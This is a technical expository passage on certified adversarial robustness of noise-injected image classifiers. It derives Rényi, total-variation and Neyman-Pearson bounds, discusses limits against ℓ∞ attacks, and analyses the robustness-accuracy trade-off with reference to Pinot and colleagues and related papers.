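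The 2019 paper by Pinot and colleagues uses an averaging argument for the Rényi divergence. The network groups noisy images by label, and the ratio of a label's two probabilities is a weighted average of the density ratios over the noisy images in its group. Since $t^\beta$ is convex for $\beta > 1$, the power of an average is at most the average of the powers, by Jensen's inequality. Grouping therefore cannot increase the sum inside the divergence.

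Applied to the three steps above, the inequality reads

$$D\big(m(x), m(x+\tau)\big) \le D\big(\mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I),\ \mathcal{N}(x+\tau, \sigma^2 I)\big).$$

The right-hand side depends only on $\sigma$ and $\tau$, not on the weights, the number of layers or the training method, so the bound holds even if the attacker knows all of these. It also holds for a network with random weights, even though such a network would misclassify most images. The third step can also include other operations, such as clipping the noisy values to the valid range or adding more independent noise, provided that the procedure is the same for every input image.

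Discarding some of the noisy images breaks this condition. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, study systems that drop some noisy inputs, such as those on which the network has low confidence, and count labels among the rest. In one of their examples, the inputs are points on a line and the Gaussian noise has standard deviation 1. The system keeps a noisy input only if it falls below −1, where the label is "left", or above +1, where the label is "right". The label "left" gets 57.6% of the kept draws for an input at −0.1 and 49.2% for an input at 0.01. Moving the input by 0.11 therefore changes the share by 0.083, although the two Gaussians are only 0.044 apart in TV. The change exceeds the TV distance because the chance that a noisy input is kept depends on where the original input is.

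Counting "discarded" as an extra label restores the inequality, since nothing is then thrown away. Khilji and colleagues also prove that the ordinary Gaussian comparison still holds after filtering if the region of kept inputs is convex. This result doesn't apply to the example, because the region there has a hole in the middle.

### The two Gaussian formulas

It remains to compute the distance between the two clouds. For the Rényi divergence, let $g$ and $g'$ be the densities of the clouds around $x$ and $x+\tau$, and write a noisy version of the attacked image as $z = x + \tau + w$. Then

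$$\ln\frac{g(z)}{g'(z)} = \frac{\|w\|_2^2 - \|w+\tau\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{\langle w, \tau\rangle}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\tau\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Since $w$ is Gaussian noise, $\langle w, \tau\rangle$ is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2\|\tau\|_2^2$. With $r = \|\tau\|_2/\sigma$, the log ratio is therefore normal with mean $-r^2/2$ and variance $r^2$. The average of $e^{\beta L}$ for a normal variable $L$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ is $e^{\beta\mu + \beta^2 v/2}$, so

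$$D_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta-1}\ln e^{-\beta r^2/2 + \beta^2 r^2/2} = \frac{\beta r^2}{2} \le \frac{\beta\alpha^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For TV, the event with the largest difference in probability is the set where $g \ge g'$. These are the noisy images closer to $x$ than to $x+\tau$, and a flat boundary halfway between the two centres separates them from the rest. A draw from the cloud around $x$ stays on its own side if the noise in the direction of $\tau$ is less than $\|\tau\|_2/2$. This has probability $\Phi(\|\tau\|_2/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A draw from the other cloud lands on that side with probability $1 - \Phi(\|\tau\|_2/2\sigma)$. The difference is

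$$D_{TV} = 2\Phi\left(\frac{\|\tau\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1 \le 2\Phi\left(\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

A network whose decision boundary is exactly this halfway plane attains the limit, so no smaller $\epsilon$ can hold for all networks.

The normal density peaks at zero, where it equals $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the TV limit is at most $\alpha/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.4\,\alpha/\sigma$, and very close to this when $\alpha$ is small. Halving the attacker's budget or doubling the noise then halves $\epsilon$. The table compares the exact limit with this approximation and with the indirect route, which computes the Rényi divergence of order 1 and converts it to TV.

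| $\alpha/\sigma$ | Exact TV limit | $\alpha/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ | TV limit through Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.199 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.399 | 0.487 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 0.954 | 1.596 | 1.000 |

For $\alpha = \sigma = 0.5$, with image values from −1 to 1, the third row applies. The indirect route gives a limit of 0.487, compared with the exact limit of 0.383. Order 1 is the best to convert from, because the Gaussian divergence grows in proportion to the order $\beta$. At order 2 the divergence is 1 and the converted limit is 0.674.

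Noise of this strength has a standard deviation equal to a quarter of the full range of image values. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise vector has a typical length of $0.5\sqrt{3072}$, or about 27.7, compared with 0.5 for the attack. But almost all of that length lies in directions perpendicular to $\tau$, which do not help to hide the attack. Along $\tau$, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5 regardless of $d$, so $d$ does not appear in either formula.

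The 2021 preprint by Pinot and colleagues misprints the Rényi formula. Its theorem gives $\beta\alpha^2/(2\sigma)$, but its proof ends with the correct $\beta\alpha^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The printed formula understates the divergence whenever $\sigma$ is below 1. At $\alpha = \sigma = 0.5$ and order 1, it gives 0.25 instead of 0.5. Converting 0.25 to a bound on the TV distance gives 0.349, but the distance can reach 0.383.

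Pinot and colleagues also allow noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. In both formulas, $\sqrt{\tau^\top \Sigma^{-1} \tau}$ then replaces $\|\tau\|_2/\sigma$. An $\ell_2$ attacker can put the whole perturbation into the direction with the least noise, so for a fixed total amount of noise, the worst-case bound is best when the noise is equally strong in every direction.

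### Noise at a hidden layer

The noise can be added inside the network instead of to the image. In the 2019 paper, the layers before the noise compute a function $\psi$. The classifier adds noise to $\psi(x)$ and passes the result through the remaining layers. By the data processing inequality, those layers cannot increase the distance between the distributions for the original and attacked images. The earlier layers matter because they determine how far apart the two distributions are once the noise is added.

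The quantity to control is the *sensitivity* of $\psi$, the greatest distance by which an allowed attack can move its output:

$$\Delta = \sup_{\|x - x'\|_A \le \alpha} \|\psi(x) - \psi(x')\|_B.$$

The two norms may differ. Norm $A$ measures the attack on the image, and norm $B$ is chosen to suit the noise, such as the $\ell_2$ norm for Gaussian noise. Replacing $\alpha$ with $\Delta$ in the formulas gives a Rényi limit of $\beta\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ and a TV limit of $2\Phi(\Delta/2\sigma) - 1$.

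Suppose the first layer multiplies the image by a matrix that can stretch a vector to three times its length. An attack with $\alpha = 0.5$ can then move the layer's output by 1.5. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the TV limit rises from 0.383 to 0.866, and bringing it back to 0.383 requires $\sigma = 1.5$. Training can easily cause this, because larger first-layer weights make the signal stronger relative to a fixed amount of noise. Larger weights also raise the sensitivity by the same factor, so a defender who adds noise at a hidden layer must measure or limit the sensitivity of the layers before it.

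For a single linear layer, the sensitivity is $\alpha$ times the largest singular value of its matrix. For several layers, the usual upper bound multiplies their Lipschitz constants, and Pinot and colleagues note that such constants grow with depth in deterministic networks. Adding noise at an early layer avoids most of this growth. If a network adds noise at every layer, as in the random self-ensemble of Liu and colleagues, the bound from the first noisy layer still holds because the later noise counts as further processing.

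### Laplace noise and the exponential family

The 2019 paper proves a similar result for other kinds of noise. An exponential family is a set of distributions whose densities have the form

$$p(z) = \exp\{\langle t(z), \theta\rangle - u(\theta) + k(z)\},$$

where $\theta$ is a parameter, $t$ and $k$ are fixed functions, and $u(\theta)$ makes the total probability 1. The theorem requires that $t$ and $k$ have a modulus of continuity, meaning a function $\omega$ such that a move of length $s$ changes $t$ by at most $\omega_t(s)$, wherever the move starts, and likewise for $k$. The noisy classifier is then Rényi-robust at every order, with

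$$\epsilon = \|\theta\|_2\,\omega_t(\Delta) + \omega_k(\Delta).$$

The proof bounds the divergence of infinite order. The logarithm of the density ratio is a difference between exponents. The term $u(\theta)$ cancels, and the moduli of continuity bound the other two terms.

Laplace noise is the standard example. Each number in the image gets independent noise with density $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|z|/b}$ and standard deviation $\sigma = b\sqrt{2}$. Here $t(z) = \|z\|_1 = \sum_i |z_i|$, $\theta = -1/b$ and $k$ is constant. By the triangle inequality, moving $z$ by $\tau$ changes $\|z\|_1$ by at most $\|\tau\|_1$. Against an attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget, who may change the numbers by a total of $\alpha$, the limit is therefore

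$$\epsilon = \frac{\alpha}{b} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\alpha}{\sigma}.$$

The Gaussian also belongs to the exponential family, but the theorem does not cover it. Its $t$ includes $\|z\|_2^2$, and shifting $z$ by $\tau$ changes this term by $2\langle z, \tau\rangle + \|\tau\|_2^2$, which is unbounded in $z$. The density ratio of two shifted Gaussians is therefore unbounded, and their divergence of infinite order is infinite. The ratio is extreme only for noisy images that almost never occur, so the averages at finite orders, calculated directly above, stay finite.

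Laplace noise, unlike Gaussian noise, thus limits the factor by which any event's probability can change. Measured in TV, however, Laplace noise does worse than its association with $\ell_1$ attacks suggests. The table compares three kinds of noise with the same standard deviation when an attacker changes a single number by $\sigma$.

| Noise | TV distance | Rényi divergence of infinite order |
|---|---|---|
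| Uniform | 0.289 | infinite |
| Gaussian | 0.383 | infinite |
| Laplace | 0.507 | 1.414 |

Uniform noise also did better than Laplace noise in experiments with randomised smoothing, which reports the most frequent label over many noisy runs. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) measured the share of CIFAR-10 test images that a smoothed network labels correctly with a proof that no $\ell_1$ attack of size 1 changes the label. The share was 59% with uniform noise, compared with 39% for the best earlier result with Laplace noise. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the shares were 49% and 40%.

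### The cost against $\ell_\infty$ attacks

An $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $\alpha$ can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to $\alpha\sqrt{d}$, and the Gaussian formulas must use this length. A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3072$ values, each from 0 to 1. A common benchmark lets the attack change each value by up to 8/255, so its $\ell_2$ length can reach $(8/255)\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$.

Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ on this scale is as strong as noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ on the scale from −1 to 1. Against this attack it gives a TV limit of 0.9995, which guarantees practically nothing. Lowering the limit to 0.383 again requires $\sigma = 1.74$, which is much larger than the whole range from black to white. Larger images need even more noise, because at 299 × 299 pixels the same 8/255 per number can add up to a length of 16.2.

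Another noise distribution might conceivably handle such attacks better, but three papers from 2020 largely rule this out. The one closest to the theory of randomised classifiers is by Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They start from the condition that shifting the noise by any allowed attack changes its distribution by at most $\epsilon$ in TV. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they prove that every noise distribution with this property satisfies

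$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\|\eta\|_2^2 \ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The left-hand side is the mean square of the noise per number, and it must grow in proportion to $d$. With image values between 0 and 1, attacks of 8/255 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the root-mean-square noise must be at least 0.58 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 5.4 for a 299 × 299 image. Gaussian noise needs $\sigma = 6.9$ in the CIFAR-10 case. The factor between 0.58 and 6.9 does not grow with $d$, and Blum and colleagues did not try to make their constants tight.

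The proof begins with noise on a line and a shift of length $s$. Intervals of length $s$ divide the line, so the shift moves the probability of each interval onto the next. Very distant intervals have almost no probability. Between one of them and any chosen interval, the intervals at which the probability rises together form a single event, and the shift changes the probability of this event by at most $\epsilon$. No interval can therefore hold more than $\epsilon$, and the noise must spread over at least $1/\epsilon$ intervals. In $d$ dimensions, the corners of the attacker's cube give at least $d/2$ mutually perpendicular shifts, each with an $\ell_2$ length of at least $\alpha\sqrt{d/2}$. The noise must be wide in all of these directions at once, and the widths combine by Pythagoras' theorem.

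*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler argument for the same dependence on $d$, for noise that is independent and identically distributed across the numbers in the image. The argument uses a classifier that compares the sum of all the numbers with a threshold. The noise in the sum has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who adds $\alpha$ to every number shifts the sum by $\alpha d$, which is $\alpha\sqrt{d}/\sigma$ standard deviations, whatever the shape of the noise distribution.

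Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise has $\sigma = 0.25$, and the top of two labels has probability 0.9. Under their bound, no noise of this kind can guarantee for every network that the label stays the same when each value changes by more than about 2.6/255. Gaussian noise gives this guarantee up to about 1.5/255. Kumar and colleagues also show that uniform noise, the best of the three against $\ell_1$ attacks, is much worse than Gaussian noise here. At the same $\sigma$, changing every value by 1/255 shifts the uniform noise distribution by a TV distance of more than 0.99999, compared with 0.34 for Gaussian noise.

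The result by Yang and colleagues is the most general. It covers noise whose distribution varies with the image, and it limits the accuracy a defender can certify, whereas Blum and colleagues bound the size of the noise. A certificate that uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise cannot give nontrivial accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks much larger than order $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Yang and colleagues point out that needing large noise is only indirect evidence that accuracy must suffer. An experiment by Blum and colleagues supports this. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and raised the noise in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The certified accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks was similar at all three sizes. The enlarged images show the same picture with more pixels, so a network can average neighbouring pixels to cancel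 much of the extra noise. The barrier is most damaging when the extra pixels carry fine detail that the classifier needs.

Gaussian noise can still certify robustness to small $\ell_\infty$ attacks on images the size of CIFAR-10's. Blum and colleagues used noise of $\sigma = 0.12$ to certify 62.6% of the test images against attacks of 2/255, which have an $\ell_2$ length of at most 0.435. This was the best result among the seven methods they compared.

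### Using knowledge of the network

All these limits apply to guarantees that ignore how the network works inside. The data processing inequality gives such a guarantee, which is its main attraction but also the reason the limits apply to it. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, including Pinot, 2022) argues that the limits come from the certificates, not the noise. The standard certificate assumes the worst network that gives the observed label probabilities, and the actual network may be much more stable.

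They prove this for $\ell_2$ attacks and noise drawn uniformly from a ball. If the network's decision boundary is a sharply pointed cone, the standard certificate can approach 0 in high dimensions while the true probability of the label under attack stays close to 1. On CIFAR-10, they compared label probabilities under two noise radii 0.05 apart. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the label's probability was higher at the larger radius. Under their theory, this cannot happen where the standard certificate is the best possible.

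As a remedy, Ettedgui and colleagues probe the network with several noise distributions before issuing the guarantee, but still use only one for predictions. With enough distributions, the certificate comes as close as desired to the true worst case. However, the number required in their general proof grows exponentially with $d$, and they can reduce it only with prior knowledge of the decision boundary. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses information about the classifier, in this case its Lipschitz continuity, to derive a larger guaranteed radius.

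Blum and colleagues suggest, as future work, first reducing the dimension of the image, for example with principal component analysis. The sensitivity formula shows this would not automatically help. If the first layer keeps only the overall brightness, scaled to preserve $\ell_2$ length, adding 8/255 to every number in the image still moves the layer's output by the full 1.74. Any gain would have to come from the signal, because real differences between images also add up across pixels, and from adding no noise in the discarded directions.

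## How much accuracy an attack can cost a given classifier

An attack that can only slightly change a classifier's output distribution can only slightly reduce its accuracy. Pinot and colleagues prove three versions of this statement and sketch a fourth, more general one. We can compare them using a network they trained in 2019 with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, which labelled 82.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Suppose its true risk is 0.176 and the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of $\alpha = 0.5$, so that $\alpha = \sigma$. The guaranteed accuracy is one minus the upper bound on the adversarial risk.

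### The additive bound from total variation

Fix an example $(x, y)$ and an allowed perturbation $\tau$. "The answer is wrong" is an event, namely the set of all labels except $y$. If the classifier is $(\alpha, \epsilon)$-robust in TV, the probability of this event can rise by at most $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(m(x+\tau), y) \le \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(m(x), y) + \epsilon.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $\tau$, so the inequality also holds for the attacker's best choice. Averaging over examples gives

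$$\mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{adv}}(m; \alpha) \le \mathcal{R}(m) + \epsilon.$$

The adversarial gap is therefore at most $\epsilon$. In the running example, the Gaussian formula gives $\epsilon = 2\Phi(1/2) - 1 = 0.383$, and the guaranteed accuracy is 0.824 − 0.383 = 0.441.

No smaller bound holds for every TV-robust classifier. The fair coin toss between $f_1$ and $f_2$ has $\epsilon = 1/2$, risk 1/4 and adversarial risk 3/4, so the gap between its two risks is exactly $\epsilon$.

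### The multiplicative bound from the Rényi divergence

Let $q$ be the probability of a wrong answer without an attack and $q'$ the probability under attack. Merge the labels into two groups, "wrong" and "right". By the data processing inequality, merging cannot increase the Rényi divergence, so a classifier that is $(\alpha, \epsilon)$-robust at order $\beta > 1$ satisfies

$$q\left(\frac{q'}{q}\right)^{\beta} + (1-q)\left(\frac{1-q'}{1-q}\right)^{\beta} \le e^{(\beta-1)\epsilon}.$$

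The second term is never negative. Dropping it and solving for $q'$ gives

$$q' \le \left(e^{\epsilon} q\right)^{\frac{\beta-1}{\beta}}.$$

Pinot and colleagues take this inequality from Langlois and co-authors without proving it. The exponent is below 1, so the right-hand side is a concave function of $q$, one whose graph bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. Averaging over examples therefore gives

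$$\mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{adv}}(m; \alpha) \le \left(e^{\epsilon}\,\mathcal{R}(m)\right)^{\frac{\beta-1}{\beta}}.$$

At infinite order the exponent is 1, and an attack can multiply the risk by at most $e^\epsilon$. Gaussian noise has no finite $\epsilon$ at infinite order, so the defender has to choose a finite $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ improves the exponent but raises $\epsilon = \beta\alpha^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Write $r = \alpha/\sigma$ and $L = \ln(1/\mathcal{R}(m))$. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives the best order, $\beta = \sqrt{2L}/r$, and the bound becomes

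$$\mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{adv}}(m; \alpha) \le \exp\left(-\left(\sqrt{L} - \frac{r}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2\right),$$

as long as $r < \sqrt{2L}$. In the running case $L = 1.737$, the best order is about 1.86, and the adversarial risk is at most 0.69. The guaranteed accuracy is only about 0.31, well below the 0.441 from TV. Part of the loss comes from the dropped term. Keeping it and using order 1 would raise the guarantee to about 0.37.

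For an accurate classifier, the multiplicative bound is instead the tighter one. With a risk of 0.001 and the same ratio of attack to noise, it limits the adversarial risk to 0.025, compared with 0.384 for the TV bound. For $\alpha = \sigma$, the multiplicative bound is tighter when the risk is below about 8%.

### The additive bound with entropy

The oldest of the three bounds, from the 2019 paper, compares two answers. Draw $\hat{y}$ from $m(x)$ and, independently, $\hat{y}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ from $m(x+\tau)$. If the attacked answer is wrong and the original answer is right, the two answers differ. The rise in the loss is therefore at most the probability that they differ:

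$$\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(m(x+\tau), y) - \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(m(x), y) \le 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} m(x)_k\, m(x+\tau)_k.$$

The sum is the average of $m(x+\tau)_k$ when $k$ follows $m(x)$. By Jensen's inequality it is at least the exponential of the average logarithm, which splits into two familiar quantities:

$$\sum_k m(x)_k\, m(x+\tau)_k \ \ge\ \exp\left(\sum_k m(x)_k \ln m(x+\tau)_k\right) = e^{-D_1(m(x),\, m(x+\tau)) - H(m(x))}.$$

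Here $H(\rho) = -\sum_k \rho_k \ln \rho_k$ is the Shannon entropy, which is 0 if one label has all the probability and $\ln K$ if all labels are equally likely. Since $D_1 \le D_\beta \le \epsilon$, averaging gives

$$\mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{adv}}(m; \alpha) - \mathcal{R}(m) \le 1 - e^{-\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[e^{-H(m(x))}\right].$$

The proof uses only $D_1$, so the best order for Gaussian noise is 1, where $\epsilon = 0.5$ in the running case. The guaranteed accuracy is $e^{-0.5}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-H}] - 0.176$. Since $e^{-H}$ is at most 1, the guarantee is at most 0.431, which is less than the TV guarantee. To reach 0.431, the network would have to give the same answer on every draw for almost every image. If every image had loss 0.176, with all of its errors going to one other label, the entropy would be 0.465 and the guarantee would fall to 0.205.

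The bound is loosest where the classifier is most stable. When $\epsilon = 0$, the true gap is zero, but the bound is $1 - \mathbb{E}[e^{-H}]$. For example, a classifier that ignores the image and picks one of ten labels uniformly has $\epsilon = 0$ and entropy $\ln 10$, so no attack can change its risk, but the bound is $1 - 1/10 = 0.9$.

This happens because two independent answers from the same distribution often differ, and the proof counts every such difference as damage by the attacker. In the earlier cat picture example, the attack raises the loss by 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.5. Independent draws differ with probability 0.57, and Jensen's inequality raises the bound to 0.59. But the first step of the proof works for any coupling, meaning any joint way of drawing the two answers. With the best coupling, the answers differ with probability equal to the TV distance, here 0.2, and the argument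 becomes another proof of the TV bound.

The supplement to the 2019 paper by Pinot and colleagues gives a version for TV-robust classifiers that has the same flaw. It bounds the gap by $\epsilon + 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k m(x)_k^2\right]$, which is at least $\epsilon$. The plain TV bound from 2022 made this version obsolete.

The Shannon version can still be tighter than the TV bound for weak attacks on a very confident network. But with Gaussian noise, this requires the average of $e^{-H}$ to exceed about 0.91, whatever the ratio $\alpha/\sigma$. A distribution reaches that value when it puts about 98% of its probability on one label.

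Pinot and colleagues interpret the entropy term as a sign of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They say that high entropy means a robust but useless classifier, and that entropy near zero means $\epsilon$ tends to infinity. The second claim does not hold in general, because a classifier that outputs "cat" for every input has zero entropy and $\epsilon = 0$.

### The general form, and a correction

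All these proofs limit how far the probability of an error can rise, then average over examples. Pinot and colleagues state a general version in a remark. Suppose there is a function $f$ such that, for every event $Z$ and all inputs $x$ and $x + \tau$ within $\alpha$ of each other,

$$m(x+\tau)(Z) \le f\big(m(x)(Z)\big).$$

Then, according to the remark, $\mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{adv}}(m; \alpha) \le f(\mathcal{R}(m))$. Both the 2021 preprint and the published version require $f$ to be convex. It has to be concave. Applying the condition to the event "wrong answer" gives

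$$\mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{adv}}(m; \alpha) \le \mathbb{E}\big[f\big(\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(m(x), y)\big)\big],$$

and Jensen's inequality replaces the right-hand side with the larger $f(\mathcal{R}(m))$ only if $f$ is concave. For a convex $f$ the inequality runs the other way.

The coin toss is a counterexample. It answers "+" with probability 0 or 1/2, so every event has probability 0, 1/2 or 1. Moving the input can raise a probability of 0 to at most 1/2 and a probability of 1/2 to at most 1, so the convex function $f(q) = \max(1/2, 2q)$ meets the condition. The risk is 1/4, so the remark implies that the adversarial risk is at most $f(1/4) = 1/2$, but the true value is 3/4. The concave function $f(q) = \min(q + 1/2, 1)$ also meets the condition and gives exactly 3/4.

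The slip does not affect the three theorems. The TV bound corresponds to $f(q) = q + \epsilon$, a straight line, which is both convex and concave. The multiplicative bound uses a concave function, and its proof applies Jensen's inequality in the right direction.

### The best function for Gaussian noise

For Gaussian noise, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, gives the smallest possible $f$. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the form needed here and uses it to certify the labels of individual images. The lemma also bounds the risk of a randomised classifier.

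Let $E$ be the set of noisy images that the network mislabels, and let $q$ be the probability of $E$ when the noise is centred on $x$. The attacker wants $E to be as probable as possible when the centre moves to $x + \tau$. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the noise densities centred on $x$ and $x + \tau$. The log-ratio formula in the previous section shows that $g'(z)/g(z)$ depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\tau$, and grows with that distance. Let $S$ be the half-space beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\tau$, placed so that $S$ also has probability $q$ under $g$. The ratio is then at least some value $t$ inside $S$ and at most $t$ outside.

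Since $E$ and $S$ have the same probability under $g$, the part of $E$ outside $S$ has the same probability as the part of $S$ outside $E$. Moving the centre multiplies the first part's probability by at most $t$ and the second part's by at least $t$, so $E$ is no more probable than $S$ under $g'$. The worst network for a given $q$ therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack.

The rest is a calculation in one dimension. The noise along $\tau$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attack brings the centre closer to the boundary by $\|\tau\|_2 \le \alpha$. The probability of error therefore rises from $q$ to at most

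$$f(q) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\right).$$

The slope of $f$ is $e^{-rz - r^2/2}$, where $z = \Phi^{-1}(q)$ and $r = \alpha/\sigma$. This slope falls as $q$ increases, so $f$ is concave and the step to the whole population is valid. In the running example, the guaranteed accuracy is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.824) - 1) = 0.472$.

No guarantee that depends only on the risk, $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ can be stronger. Suppose the first number in every image is +0.465 for one class and −0.465 for the other, and the network classifies by the sign of that number alone. With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, every image has loss 0.176. An attack of size 0.5 moves the number 0.035 past zero, and the accuracy falls to exactly 0.472.

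Knowing more about the losses than their average can improve the guarantee. If half the images have loss 0.02 and the other half 0.332, the average is still 0.176. Applying $f$ to each half separately gives adversarial losses of at most 0.146 and 0.714, and a guaranteed accuracy of 0.570. The TV bound does not improve, because its $f$ is a straight line.

The table gives the guaranteed accuracy for $\alpha = \sigma$ at three levels of risk. The entropy column assumes zero entropy, which gives the highest accuracy the entropy bound could guarantee.

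| Risk without attack | TV | Multiplicative, best $\beta$ | Entropy, at most | Neyman-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.176 | 0.441 | 0.312 | 0.431 | 0.472 |
| 0.05 | 0.567 | 0.649 | 0.557 | 0.740 |
| 0.001 | 0.616 | 0.975 | 0.606 | 0.982 |

The TV bound and the Neyman-Pearson bound agree at only one level of risk, $\Phi(-\alpha/2\sigma)$, which is 0.309 here. At that risk, the boundary lies halfway between the two noise clouds. For a network whose risk is close to this level, the simpler TV bound is nearly as tight.

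### Whether robustness and accuracy conflict

Pinot and colleagues argue that, because the TV bound limits the accuracy lost under attack, there are classes of randomised classifiers "for which robustness and standard accuracy may not be at odds". They present this as a challenge to earlier work on deterministic classifiers, including a paper by Zhang and co-authors that splits the adversarial risk into the ordinary risk and the extra risk from non-zero perturbations. The TV bound limits this extra risk, which is called the adversarial gap.

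The other main target is *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which proves that robustness and accuracy conflict for a simple data distribution. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95. Each of $d$ weak features is a normal variable with variance 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small.

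With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of the weak features' average is right 99.87% of the time. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who shifts every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class, which reduces the averaging rule's accuracy to 0.13%. A rule that uses only the strong feature remains 95% accurate under this attack.

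Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with accuracy $1 - \delta$ on ordinary inputs has accuracy at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ under this attack. For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy without an attack has at most 19% with one. The bound holds because attacked inputs from one class look like ordinary inputs from the other. Let $a$ be the probability of the right answer on an attacked input whose strong feature is correct, and $b$ the probability when the strong feature is wrong. Accuracy under attack is at most $pa + (1-p)b$. On ordinary inputs from the other class, the same answers are errors, and they occur with total probability $(1-p)a + pb$. This total is at most $\delta$, which gives the theorem.

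Nothing in this argument requires a deterministic classifier. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are probabilities, and the attacker shifts the features without knowing the classifier's draw. The theorem therefore covers randomised classifiers too, and one can combine it with the TV bound. If a randomised classifier is TV-robust with parameter $\epsilon$ against this attack, then $1 - \delta - \epsilon \le \frac{p}{1-p}\delta$, and hence

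$$\delta \ge (1-p)(1-\epsilon).$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the risk without an attack must be at least 4.5%, compared with 0.13% for the averaging rule.

So the two results are compatible. The TV bound limits how much accuracy an attack can take from a classifier that is already robust. The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe is about how much accuracy the defender must give up to make the classifier robust, which the TV bound does not limit. Pinot and colleagues concede that "we did not evade the trade-off between robustness and accuracy", and say only that certain classes of classifiers keep it under control. In the preprint they also claimed that for some of these classes "precision is not conflicting with robustness", but they dropped that sentence from the published version.

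How far the conflict extends to real images is less clear. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. It also constructs a problem in which the best predictor is both accurate and robust, yet adversarial training on a finite sample still lowers ordinary accuracy. A measured loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a conflict in the data themselves. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) cites a 2020 paper by Yao-Yuan Yang and co-authors, which suggests that current training methods may cause the trade-off. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues shows that a conflict can persist with unlimited data, but it doesn't show that photographs have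 the structure it assumes.

### How the trade-off returns through the noise level

With noise injection, the defender controls $\epsilon$ by choosing $\sigma$. The bounds take the risk as given, but the risk depends on $\sigma$ too, because noise that hides an attack also hides some of the image.

Adding noise can greatly reduce accuracy even without an attack, as the weak features above show. The attack shifts 10,000 features by 0.06 each, so its $\ell_2$ length is 6. To lower the TV limit to 0.383, the defender needs noise with $\sigma = 6$ on every feature. The variance of each feature then rises from 1 to 37, and the accuracy of the averaging rule without an attack falls from 99.87% to $\Phi(3/\sqrt{37})$, or 68.9%. Under attack, it is 31.1%. The gap of 0.378 is within the bound, but the classifier still relies on features that the attacker can manipulate and is much less accurate than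 the rule that uses only the strong feature.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when inputs with different labels lie close together. For a cat picture and a dog picture at distance $s$, the two accuracies add up to at most 1 plus the TV distance between the pictures' output distributions, so the average accuracy is at most $\Phi(s/2\sigma)$. At $s = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this limit is 84% for any network and any training method. At $s = 3.5$ with the same $\sigma$, it is 99.98%, so pairs of images this far apart barely limit accuracy.

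The measured loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is moderate at first and then grows. The second column below gives the accuracies that Pinot and colleagues measured in 2019, training a separate network for each noise level. The other columns give the Neyman-Pearson bounds computed from these accuracies.

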